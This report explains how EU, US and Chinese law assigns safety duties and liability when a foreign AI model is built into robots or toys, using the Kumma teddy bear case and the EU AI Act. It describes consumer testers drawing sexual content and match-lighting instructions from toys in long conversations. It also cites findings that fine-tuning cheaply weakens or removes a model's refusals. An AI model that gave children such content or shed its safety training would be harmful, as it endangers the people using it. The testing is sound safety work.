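# Regulating companies that build foreign AI models into robots and devices

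## How a model trained in one country ends up in a machine built in another

Companies that make robots, cars and toys often do not train the AI model inside their product. They download one or pay to use one over the internet, and the company that trained it may be on another continent. When such a product hurts somebody, the cause may be the model, the way the manufacturer built it in, or the way the customer used the machine. The developer, manufacturer and customer often live under different legal systems. Lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and China are working out who must make these products safe before sale and who must pay if they cause harm. They are using different tools, including safety rules, liability law, import bans and export controls.

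### Models, weights and access

An AI model of this kind is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, called weights. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text and images through the model in small units called tokens, such as a short word, part of a longer word, or a patch of a picture. A program adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. The finished model is stored as a file, which takes up about 14 gigabytes for seven billion weights at the usual precision. Anyone with a copy can run it on a good graphics card without asking permission.

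Fine-tuning means training an existing model, the base model, a little further on new data. Small firms can afford it. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) cite earlier measurements showing that it typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training.

A developer can let outsiders use its model in two main ways. With API access, the weights stay on the developer's or a host's servers, and the customer sends requests and receives answers over the internet. With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, usually under a licence. The developer cannot take them back, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of how governments treat open-weight AI, counts among the risks that current rules handle badly. Some cases fall in between. For example, a Google robot model runs on the robot's own computer,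 but in July 2026 only early-access partners could get it, according to Google DeepMind (2026).

### From camera image to movement

According to Google's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* (2025), that on-device model takes in a written instruction, camera images and numbers for the position of the robot's joints, and outputs numbers that encode movements. Engineers call this a vision-language-action model. They usually build one by taking a model that can already describe pictures and answer questions, then attaching a smaller part that they train on robot movements. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a model built this way on Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

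Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, took the same route in 2025. Its *Helix* announcement describes an open-weight model with seven billion weights that runs seven to nine times a second and condenses the scene and the spoken or typed command into a string of numbers. A smaller network, with 80 million weights, turns that string into targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. Both run on the robot. Figure did not name the open-weight model, so a buyer could not learn from the announcement who had trained it or where.

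In other robots the model only plans. Google's developer guide, *Gemini Robotics ER*, describes a model that takes in images and a request, then calls functions the robot's maker wrote. The model breaks "Put the apple in the bowl" into locating, grasping and placing, and the maker's code moves the arm.

Conventional software, which engineers write by hand and can test by ordinary methods, usually sits between the model and the motors. It may cap speed, limit force or cut the power when a laser scanner detects a person. These controls matter greatly for safety because they work even when the model is wrong, but how much they cover varies from robot to robot. *Cortex 2.0* (Aida, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a warehouse system from the German firm Sereact in which optional small neural networks encode the limits on joints and workspace, so those limits are partly learned too. Google's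 robot models should stop work when a person walks into their area, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Some robots also now use less conventional software. eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy* reported that a learned component in Figure's later Helix 02 replaced more than 109,000 lines of code.

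### An inspection robot and its supply chain

A hypothetical machine, the example robot, illustrates the legal problem. It is a 40 kg four-legged inspection robot that a German company builds and sells in the EU and the United States. It walks around factories, reading gauges and looking for leaks, with workers close by. Its on-board computer runs an open-weight model with seven billion parameters from a Chinese developer. The German company fine-tuned the model on one billion tokens of its own inspection data, which is a lot for a robot maker but very little next to the trillions of tokens used to train a typical base model. The model chooses where to walk and what to look at, while conventional software keeps the robot balanced and caps its speed. In the API variant, the robot instead sends its camera images to an American company's servers, which send back its next steps.

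Both versions resemble existing systems. *VLM4VLA* (2026), which compares the base models used in open robot systems, reports that most have between one and ten billion weights and includes a system built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The API version is similar to Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, whose inspection software switched to Google's Gemini models on 8 April 2026. In the reverse of the example robot's situation, Siemens engineers fine-tuned π0.5, a robot model from the American company Physical Intelligence, to pack accessory bags at a German factory in Erlangen.

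Six parties matter in the example robot's story:

1. the model developer in China
2. the fine-tuner, here the German company
3. the integrator, meaning whoever builds the model into a product, here the German company again
4. the importer who brings the finished robot into the United States
5. the deployer, the factory that puts it to work
6. the person it injures

Real supply chains can be longer. NVIDIA's robot model GR00T N1.7 contains a part based on NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2, which is a Qwen model that was trained further. Unlike the robot, the model has no importer. Its weights reach Germany as a download, with no customs declaration and often no contract apart from the licence. Williams and colleagues' table of actors runs from chip suppliers to users, so it can leave out the injured person, such as a worker knocked over by a robot they never used.

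### What each party can see and change

| Party | Model reached by API | Weights on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Receives the robot's requests; can alter or withdraw the model for every customer at once | Sees nothing after the download; can publish a better version but cannot install it |
| Integrator | Sees inputs and outputs; can change instructions, functions and conventional controls | Can also freeze a copy, test it at length, examine the weights and fine-tune them |
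| Importer | Sees the finished robot and its paperwork; can stop selling it | The same |
| Deployer | Sees the robot at work; can change routes, barriers and staff training | The same, and can often decline an update |
| Injured person | Sees the accident | The same |

The arrangement in the API column makes it harder to test a product before selling it, because the model can change or be withdrawn after testing. Boston Dynamics tells customers that it continuously refines the models in the cloud, so that accuracy improves without a software update, and it requires them to share data for this purpose. This helps fix faults quickly, but the model running today may differ from the one somebody tested last month. Google ended support for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Boston Dynamics had named in its April announcement, on 31 August 2026 and told developers to move to the successor. An integrator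 that had spent the summer testing version 1.6 would have had to start again.

An integrator that has the weights can learn much more, though it takes work. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes how the Siemens team did it. Operators steered two robot arms by hand through 2,535 examples of the task, which took about ten hours. The team fine-tuned π0.5 on these in rounds, watched where it failed, recorded examples of how to recover from those failures and trained it again. In the final unrestricted trials, 65% of the failed attempts left part of the bag's contents lying on top of the product, and in 23% the robot grabbed several bags at once. The success rate still fell short of the team's hopes. The team also traced a large share of the failures to cameras with a poor view of the objects, which was its own design choice and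 unrelated to Physical Intelligence's weights.

An integrator with the weights can find the faults that show up in its own task and often repair them, but it cannot see how they arose because it did not take part in the original training. It can also add faults. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data unintentionally weakened a model's safety training, both in open models and in models accessed by API. Those experiments concerned language models that should refuse harmful requests. It is much less certain that a walking robot would lose some comparable caution in the same way, but an integrator would be unwise to assume that it wouldn't.

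### Four questions for every rule

Suppose the example robot walks into a worker who is crouching beside a pallet, because the model labelled that patch of floor as clear. The worker breaks a wrist. Any law that deals with the accident, or tries to prevent the next one, runs into the same four questions:

1. Who can change the model's behaviour?
2. Who knows its faults?
3. Whom can a court or regulator reach?
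4. Who can pay?

The answers seldom point to one party. For instance, different parties in the supply chain know different things. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that users understand best what they will do with a system but may not know about weaknesses that someone further up the chain has already found. The factory's managers know that their workers crouch beside pallets, and the Chinese developer may know that its model is poor at recognising people in unusual postures, but nothing guarantees that anyone knows both.

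Regulators may also have trouble enforcing their rules against foreign developers. When Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, questioned the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot in January 2025, they replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, according to the Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data anyway. The case concerned a chatbot service and personal data, so it is better evidence of how a foreign developer may respond to a regulator than of how a product case would end. Such an order also has no effect on model weights that a German company has already downloaded.

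The company within legal reach may be small, and a young robot company can go bankrupt after a few serious injuries. *Liability for robots II* (2022) describes a 2005 proposal by Hay and Spier for a similar problem one step further down the chain, under which the manufacturer pays when the user who caused the harm is insolvent. That rule would be hard to extend to a foreign developer who gave the model away.

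### The cheapest way to prevent an accident

Economists of accident law start from prevention. Compensation moves a loss from one person to another, while prevention removes it, so the law should give the bill to whoever can prevent the harm at least cost. Guido Calabresi, who developed the idea in 1970, called this party the cheapest cost avoider. A related test comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 treated a party as careless if the burden of a precaution, B, was smaller than the probability of the accident, P, times the loss, L:

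$$B < P \times L$$

In an invented example, 500 robots injure a total of four workers a year, at €100,000 an injury. A better scanner on each robot would prevent three of the four injuries for €300 per robot per year, or €150,000 in all. Barriers along the robots' routes would prevent as many for €2,000 per robot, or €1 million in all. The Chinese developer could get the same result by retraining the model, also for €1 million. Each measure would save €300,000 a year in injuries, and only the scanner costs less than that. The integrator is therefore the cheapest avoider, and if it has to pay for the injuries, it will fit the scanner.

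But if seven robot makers build on the same flawed model, each with a fleet like this one, their scanners cost €1.05 million a year in total, and retraining the model once becomes cheaper. The cheapest avoider therefore depends on how many products share the fault, which an individual integrator cannot know. If the robots use the model through an API, the developer could install the retrained version everywhere overnight. With open weights, it could only publish a new file and hope that all seven companies adopted it.

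Whom the law holds liable hardly matters when the parties can bargain with each other. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* sets out this argument, which goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, using the example of a steam train whose sparks set fire to crops. If the railway and the farmer can strike a deal, the cheapest precaution gets taken whoever is liable. Likewise, factories that had to pay for injuries would pay the German company up to €600 more per robot for a scanner that costs €300. This works fairly well between a factory and its supplier, who have a contract and can negotiate the price. It doesn't work between an integrator and the developer of a free model, because a free download has no price to which anyone could add the cost of accidents, and the developer loses no sale when a disappointed integrator goes elsewhere.

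A foreign developer that no court can reach has little reason to spend money on the safety of other people's robots. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes from Steven Shavell's work on accident law the general point that when several parties can each reduce a harm, one that faces no liability will tend to do too little. Making the integrator fully liable has some merit, since the integrator chooses the base model and can reject one with poor documentation or test results. But the developer, which knows the training data, would still face no liability.

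Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, would abandon the cheapest cost avoider test for AI, because the person nearest the accident tends to look like the cheapest avoider but has no control over the risk. He would place liability on whoever can best observe and govern the risk across the whole system. The signs he looks for are control over training data, model architecture and monitoring, and a view of how the system performs across many users. In the API variant, these signs point fairly clearly to the American developer. For the example robot, they point to no single party, because the training data and architecture are in China, any monitoring happens in Germany, and nobody has a view of every machine that runs the model.

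*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes instead that each participant be liable for the layer it controls. That seems fair, but somebody must then prove which layer failed. The Siemens engineers could trace failures to their cameras because they had every recording and had built the workstation themselves. A worker with a broken wrist has no recordings and did not build the machine. Product liability law can avoid this problem. As *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes it, everyone in the chain of commerce is liable to the injured person, and they settle the shares among themselves afterwards. This helps the worker only if at least one of them is solvent and within the court's reach.

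## An AI teddy bear whose American supplier cut it off

In November 2025 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, stopped supplying a toymaker that had built one of its models into a teddy bear. It did so about a day after a consumer group published some of the bear's conversations. OpenAI acted under its contract, without the injured person, defendant and court that a liability claim requires.

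The bear, called Kumma, sells for $99. Its maker, FoloToy, is a Singapore company that ships the bear from China. The bear contains a box with a microphone, a speaker, a battery and an internet connection, but no language model. The bear uses a model through an API, like the API variant of the example robot, with FoloToy as the integrator and OpenAI as the model developer. The default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, though owners could pick another company's model on a web page.

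### What the testers did and found

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that has published reports on unsafe toys for 40 years, bought four AI toys for $494 in total. One could not hold an internet connection, which left the teddy bear Kumma, a stuffed rocket called Grok (unrelated to the AI model) and a small wheeled robot called Miko 3. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group's researchers asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

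In short exchanges, all three toys tended to avoid questions about adult topics. In long ones, Kumma, running GPT-4o, described sexual practices in growing detail and brought up ones the researchers had not mentioned. It also gave likely hiding places for knives, pills and matches while running GPT-4o. But the researchers had switched the bear to Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, by the time it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) listed the match advice among the findings that led OpenAI to act, though cutting off GPT-4o would not have prevented that advice.

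The researchers were adults, and they concede that a child is unlikely to raise such subjects the way they did. The toys' answers also varied between attempts, so the published conversations don't show how often the toys fail. Comparing the toys is more informative. The rocket kept to its limits much better, even in long conversations, though its fine print lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, which suggests that it also relied partly on OpenAI's models. If it did, a good part of the difference came from what each toymaker built around the model.

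OpenAI had already acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable over long exchanges, and FoloToy knew it was putting OpenAI's model in a teddy bear. The danger came from combining the two, and PIRG was the first to test that combination publicly.

### The suspension and the return

PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. The next day, PIRG announced that OpenAI had told it about the suspension (CP24, 2025), and OpenAI soon confirmed this to reporters (Landymore, *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker*). FoloToy stopped sales of all its products and promised a safety audit of the whole range.

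FoloToy paused sales only briefly. It said in a statement that it had finished a review, strengthened its content filters, sent out new safety rules through its cloud system and begun to restore sales. Malay Mail (2025) found that the bear was on the company's website again on 27 November, at the old price.

Reports conflict on which model the bear used when it came back. Futurism found two of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models among the choices on the owners' web page and concluded that the suspension appeared to be over. Gizmodo found FoloToy's site still advertising GPT-4o. AFP, also citing FoloToy's site, reported that the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Parts of the site may have been out of date, or different toys may have used different models. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* noted that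 OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what FoloToy had to prove to regain access, or whether it regained access at all. PIRG retested the bear in December and found that it no longer explained matches or sexual fetishes.

### What happens to the bears already sold

A company that uses a model through an API identifies itself with a key, a secret string of characters sent with every request. When the developer cancels the key, its servers reject the requests, and every product that depends on them loses the model at once, whether or not it has been sold. An ordinary toy recall is far less complete. Owners have to hear of it and act, and in 2025 PIRG's researchers were again able to buy recalled toys, although selling them is illegal.

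What the owner is left with depends on the integrator. Kumma's owners could change models, so a bear that lost GPT-4o could presumably have kept talking through Mistral Large, the model that had explained how to strike a match. FoloToy's statement did not mention refunds or whether any bears stopped talking. The company's new cloud rules probably applied to old bears as well as new ones.

When a machine moves, losing its model is itself a hazard. If the American developer cancels the German company's key while the example robot is crossing a gangway, conventional software has to detect that the model is no longer replying and bring the robot to a safe stop. The factory then goes without inspections until the German company has integrated and tested another model.

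A developer loses all of this control once another company downloads its model. If FoloToy had run an open-weight model on its own servers, the model's developer could not have cut it off and would probably have learned about the bear from the news. The developer could have done little except allege a breach of the licence. FoloToy could still have changed the bear's behaviour, because it would have been running the model itself. With the example robot, the factory would also have to install the fix. Some integrators rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, which can close their account, but they can move to another host and use the same model.

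### What developers ask of toymakers

When PIRG asked OpenAI about toys before publishing, the company pointed to its usage policies, which require businesses that build on its models to "keep minors safe" and forbid them to expose minors to sexual or violent content. OpenAI later told Fox Business, for *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, that these rules apply to every developer using its API and that it monitors and enforces them. It also supplies tools for detecting harmful content, though Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toymakers have to use them. OpenAI confirmed to PIRG that children under 13 may not use its models, which is hard to reconcile with supplying a talking teddy bear.

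Other AI companies have different rules on products for minors. Google's terms for its Gemini API bar developers from using it in services directed at under-18s. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, allows products for minors if the company building them adds safeguards such as age checks and content filters.

In March 2026 PIRG staff signed up as developers with several companies to test how much of this a new customer would notice. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and required little beyond an email address and a credit card number, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*. Only Anthropic asked what the testers meant to build and whether it was for minors. The group then took about 15 minutes to make chatbots that posed as teddy bears, da Costa reported in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. PIRG also found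 more than two dozen toys that sellers advertised as running on leading models. According to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, PIRG attributed this to age limits that apply to the person who chats with the model but often not to the company that builds a product on it.

The question takes almost no effort to ask on a sign-up form. A toymaker could lie, but a truthful answer would give the developer a reason to look at that customer's traffic before a consumer group investigates.

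### Customers barred by country or owner

Developers also turn companies away for reasons unrelated to the product. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other countries it does not serve. A company can get around such a block by opening a subsidiary abroad. Anthropic closed this route to its own models in September 2025 by barring companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, including China, regardless of where the subsidiary operates. It cited security risks, arguing that Chinese law can compel companies to share data with the state, and that such companies could use its models to help China's military or to train rival models.

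A location check would rely on FoloToy's Singapore address, while Anthropic's rule would require someone to find out who owns FoloToy. European robot makers can fail the ownership test too. KUKA, a well-known German maker of industrial robots, belongs to the Chinese appliance group Midea, so the rule appears to exclude it.

Rules like this may serve their security purpose, but they do nothing to make a toy or robot safer, and they may do some harm. A barred company still needs a model, and it can turn to a Chinese supplier, as Kumma's maker may have done if AFP's account is right, or download an open-weight model, which its developer cannot cut off.

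### More toys, more tests and the first laws

Other AI toys besides Kumma also gave unsuitable responses. In December 2025 NBC News bought five and found both sexual talk and Chinese Communist Party talking points (*AI kids' toys talk about sex*). In January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026), a group that reviews media for families, judged 27% of the AI toy outputs in its tests unsuitable for children, although every toy had guardrails. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) gives the example of Miko 3, which suggested the roof or a window when asked for a good place to jump from, and added a reminder to be safe.

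PIRG tested seven toys for its November 2026 report. Two of them, a panda from GoLabs and a plastic bunny from Alilo, gave sexually explicit answers and directions for finding dangerous objects, and their filters weakened as conversations went on, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The bunny had also failed the year before, and Alilo had then promised a detailed review. This time Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats.

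Retailers reacted faster than legislators. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reported that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys PIRG had flagged. On 23 November more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend all chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. The coalition had found over 50 on Amazon's American site, many of them promoted for children as young as three although their age settings were 16 to 18. Amazon first replied that its sellers must obey the law. By 3 December it was removing many AI toys and tightening its checks on new ones, according to *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026).

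The GUARD Act, a bill that two US senators announced in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for minors. In March 2026, two other senators asked the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to investigate whether Mattel and other toymakers were marketing unsuitable AI toys (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children*, 2026).

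California went further on 10 September 2026, when its governor signed 13 bills to protect children online. One limits how long minors may talk to chatbots, requires operators to alert parents to threats of self-harm and makes operators liable if they fail to act, Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. California will also pause sales of chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January 2027, according to *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards* (2026) on toynews-online.biz, though that is a small blog and a weak source for a point of law. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) reported that consumer advocates want other states to ban such toys too. The EU regulates toys through product-safety law, with checks before sale.

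### Whether the contract was enough

The cut-off arguably worked. OpenAI acted within a day against a company on another continent, which few regulators could match, and a year later the bear was still behaving acceptably. The bad publicity and FoloToy's own halt to sales must also have helped.

But the fault came to light through a consumer group with $494 worth of toys, not through the contract. Although OpenAI monitors its API, either the monitoring missed the explicit GPT-4o replies or nobody acted on what it caught. It is unclear how long children had been talking to the bear by then. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the bear had run on that model for at most eighteen months. Alilo's bunny is more worrying because it failed again in 2026, after public exposure in 2025.

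The costs fell unevenly. FoloToy lost up to two weeks of sales and paid for an audit, while OpenAI lost one customer's fees, perhaps only briefly. PIRG paid for the long-conversation test that FoloToy could have run before selling the bear. Parents had spent $99 on a toy that needed repair, and because they were not party to FoloToy's agreement with OpenAI, they could not enforce its rules or claim anything under it. If a child had followed the match instructions and been burned, the family would have had to sue, and American courts are still deciding when a model's supplier can be sued.

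## The EU AI Act's duties for a foreign model built into a European robot

OpenAI could cut FoloToy off because FoloToy had accepted its terms. In the EU, a model developer also has duties that do not depend on any contract. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models to document them and give information about them to businesses that build on them. These duties began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission enforces them through its AI Office and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The rules apply to developers anywhere in the world, but those who publish small open-weight models, which many robot makers choose, have the fewest duties. Separate parts of the Act, including Article 25 and the 2026 amendments for machinery, cover the finished robot.

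### Which models count

The Act's definition is loose: a general-purpose model can competently do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into many different systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. The Commission normally counts a model if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. For large language models, the guidelines offer an approximation:

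$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Here C is the number of operations, P the number of weights and D the number of training tokens, including repeats. The factor of six is the sum of about two operations per weight to read each token and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with seven billion weights therefore reaches 10²³ operations after about 2.4 trillion tokens. The language models in the Commission's worked examples all have fewer than seven billion weights and were trained on between 3 and 36 trillion tokens, so the example robot's base model very probably counts.

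Models made only for robots are harder to classify. The Commission's examples exclude models that can only play chess, forecast the weather or transcribe speech, however much computing went into them, but none of the examples covers robots. A vision-language-action model that outputs movements and no text fails the language part of the test. The Commission could still count it if it "exceptionally" showed real generality, and a developer that advertises one model for folding laundry, packing boxes and clearing tables would invite that argument. Until somebody settles this, the company that trained the movement model may have no duties under these rules, while the developer of the language model it is built on has several.

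### What the model's provider must do

Whoever develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market under its own name is the model's provider, wherever it is based. Under the guidelines, uploading the weights to a public repository for download in the EU counts as putting the model on the market, even if the download is free. The company that uploaded the weights is the provider, not the repository's host. The Chinese developer of the example robot's model can therefore become a provider without an office, customer or contract in Europe.

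As the European Commission sets out in its FAQ on these rules, every provider starts with four duties:

1. Keep technical documentation on the model's design, training, testing, computing and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request.
2. Give companies that want to build on the model information about its capabilities, limits, training data and technical requirements, without waiting for them to ask.
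3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out.
4. Publish a summary of the content used for training.

The information for integrators matters most to the German company. If the Chinese developer knew that its model was poor at recognising people in unusual postures, the company should be able to read about it there. But the four duties only concern information and copyright, so they don't oblige the developer to correct a fault or to check how the model performs in a robot.

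A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it puts the model on the market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. This gives regulators a contact in the EU who must reply, but the Act's fines fall on the provider, and the representative does not insure anyone against injuries.

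The Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that line. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the Commission considers factors such as the model's size, training data and number of registered users. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

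The example robot's base model is very unlikely to reach this class. With seven billion weights, it would need about 240 trillion training tokens, more than six times as many as any model in the Commission's examples. If it was trained to imitate a larger "parent" model (distillation), the computing spent on the parent does not count. The large models in the API variant can reach this class. If one of them contributed to an accident that seriously harmed someone's health, its developer would have to report the incident to the AI Office, while the developer of the small open model would have no such duty after the same accident.

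Even the extra duties were written for less ordinary dangers than a robot walking into a worker. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

### The exemption for open models

The Act does not require providers of models under a free and open-source licence to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, supply information to integrators or appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, because the weights reveal little about the training data.

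| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for integrators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if based abroad | Yes | No | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

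The European Commission reads the open-source exemption narrowly. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, change and pass on the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research, forbids redistribution or requires a separate agreement once a product has more than a certain number of users, though narrow restrictions for public safety are acceptable. Meta's Llama licences require a separate agreement above 700 million monthly users, so Llama does not qualify on this reading. The Apache 2.0 licence, which Alibaba uses for many of its Qwen models, has none of the disqualifying terms.

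A provider also loses the exemption if it charges for the model indirectly, for example by offering it only on its own website with paid access or advertising, or by selling support without which the model doesn't work. It can sell optional services without losing the exemption.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must still publish the model's architecture and information about its use, including its capabilities and limitations and the tools needed to build it into other systems. An honest and detailed model card would give the German company much of what it needs, but the company loses the right to further information. The European Commission notes that companies building on a model can complain to the AI Office if its provider breaks the rules, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes a new reporting channel for them.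 Neither helps much if the provider had no duty to write the missing document.

The Act exempts open models from some duties on the grounds that they help research and innovation and are already transparent. Having the weights does let the German company test the model as much as it likes, but it cannot find out by inspecting them whether the training pictures included people crouching. The exemption also means that a Chinese company that gives its model away does not need a representative in the EU, as it would if it sold access, even though a model's transparency does not make its foreign developer easier to reach.

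Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This deadline applies to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that Alibaba released in January 2025 and that is used in one of the open robot systems mentioned earlier. A robot that goes on sale in 2026 can therefore contain a model whose developer does not yet have to publish even the training summary.

### When a robot maker becomes a model provider

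The German company fine-tuned its model, and the Act does not specify when such a change makes the company a provider too. Under the guidelines, a company becomes the provider of the modified model when it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is whether the company's own training used more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

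If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations (about 3.3 × 10²²) for ordinary models and a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk.

The German company trained a model with seven billion weights on one billion tokens:

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{9} \approx 4.2 \times 10^{19}$$

The compute used for this fine-tuning is about 800 times below the fallback threshold. Even with ten passes through the data, it would be 80 times below. If the Chinese developer disclosed that it had used, say, 18 trillion tokens, the main test would apply, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10²³, and the robot maker would be 6,000 times below it. So the robot maker does not become a model provider, and no ordinary fine-tuning would bring it close. The European Commission says in its FAQ that it set the threshold high so that most companies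 that adapt models would stay outside these rules.

Larger fleets could eventually collect enough training data to make a company a provider. If the company's 500 robots each record one picture a second for eight hours a day, and each picture makes 256 tokens, the fleet collects about 3.7 billion tokens a day. A company that kept everything and trained on all of it once would pass the fallback threshold after about 215 days of operation. Under the main test, with 18 trillion tokens in the original training, it would take more than four years. The less a foreign developer reveals about its training, therefore, the sooner its European customers may become providers. Customers can avoid this by making their own estimate, for which the European Commission allows an error of 30%.

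If the German company became a provider, its duties would cover only its modification. It would have to document its changes, describe its own data and apply a copyright policy to that data. But if a model has systemic risk, a company that modifies it heavily enough takes on the full set of safety duties and must notify the Commission.

When a model is fine-tuned through an API, it is hard to say who fine-tuned it, because the customer supplies the data but the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment and suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor, which would usually point to the developer.

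### Models whose licences exclude Europe

Some developers try to avoid EU regulation by forbidding the use of their models in the EU. Tencent's community licence for many of its Hunyuan models grants rights worldwide except in the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Meta did not license the image-reading models in Llama 3.2, or later Llama 4, to companies with their principal place of business in the EU or to individuals who live there.

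The Commission's guidelines give the example of a developer that supplies a model to another company outside the EU, which builds it into a system and sells the system in the EU. The Commission regards the model as having reached the EU market along with the system, and normally treats the developer as the model's provider. But if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including the model's integration into systems meant for sale there, the company that built the model into its system becomes the model's provider.

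Under this rule, Tencent's licence looks like a clear exclusion of the EU market, since it also forbids using the models or their output outside the permitted territory. Meta's restriction does not apply to end users of a product that contains the models, so an American robot maker could build on Llama 4 and sell the robot to a German factory without breaking that clause. Meta's licence is therefore hard to call an unequivocal exclusion, and Meta would probably remain the provider.

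An integrator is much worse off using a model whose developer has clearly excluded the EU than doing ordinary fine-tuning. The company becomes the model's provider even if it changes no weights, so the one-third threshold doesn't help. The rule that limits duties to the modification was written for companies that modify models, and does not obviously cover this case. The open-source exemption does not apply either, because a licence that bars a whole region does not let everyone use the model. An American company that built Hunyuan into an inspection robot for the German market would have to summarise training data it had never seen and have a representative in the EU. It would also be in breach of Tencent's licence.

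In practice the rule works as a ban, and a fairly sensible one. Without it, a developer could publish its model worldwide, add one sentence to the licence and leave nobody responsible under the Act when the model was used in European products. The rule puts the burden on the company that can most easily avoid it by choosing another model. But it may catch a small manufacturer that never read the licence, and it doesn't help regulators reach the developer.

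The Commission's wording does not clearly cover the example robot. It describes a model that changes hands outside the EU, while the German company would download Hunyuan in Germany. If the file is freely available there, one can argue either that Tencent has put it on the EU market whatever the licence says, or that the licence makes the download unauthorised and the German company responsible. The guidelines do not decide between these readings and do not bind the courts. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

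### Should companies that modify models do more?

A small amount of training may change a model a great deal, which is an argument against a high threshold for modifiers. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung warn that such changes, which can add capabilities as well as weaken safety training, make rules for the original developer much less effective. Removing a model's refusals may take thousands of times less computing than the guidelines' threshold of a third of the original training. Under the guidelines, either the original provider would be responsible for the modified model or nobody would.

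The three authors are nonetheless cautious about regulating the modifiers directly, because modifiers are numerous and varied, and most do nothing dangerous. They expect that rules requiring the original developers to reduce the risks of modification will be necessary, for example by limiting which changes customers can make. They see a case for direct duties where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level, and also consider softer tools such as clearer liability law and voluntary guidance.

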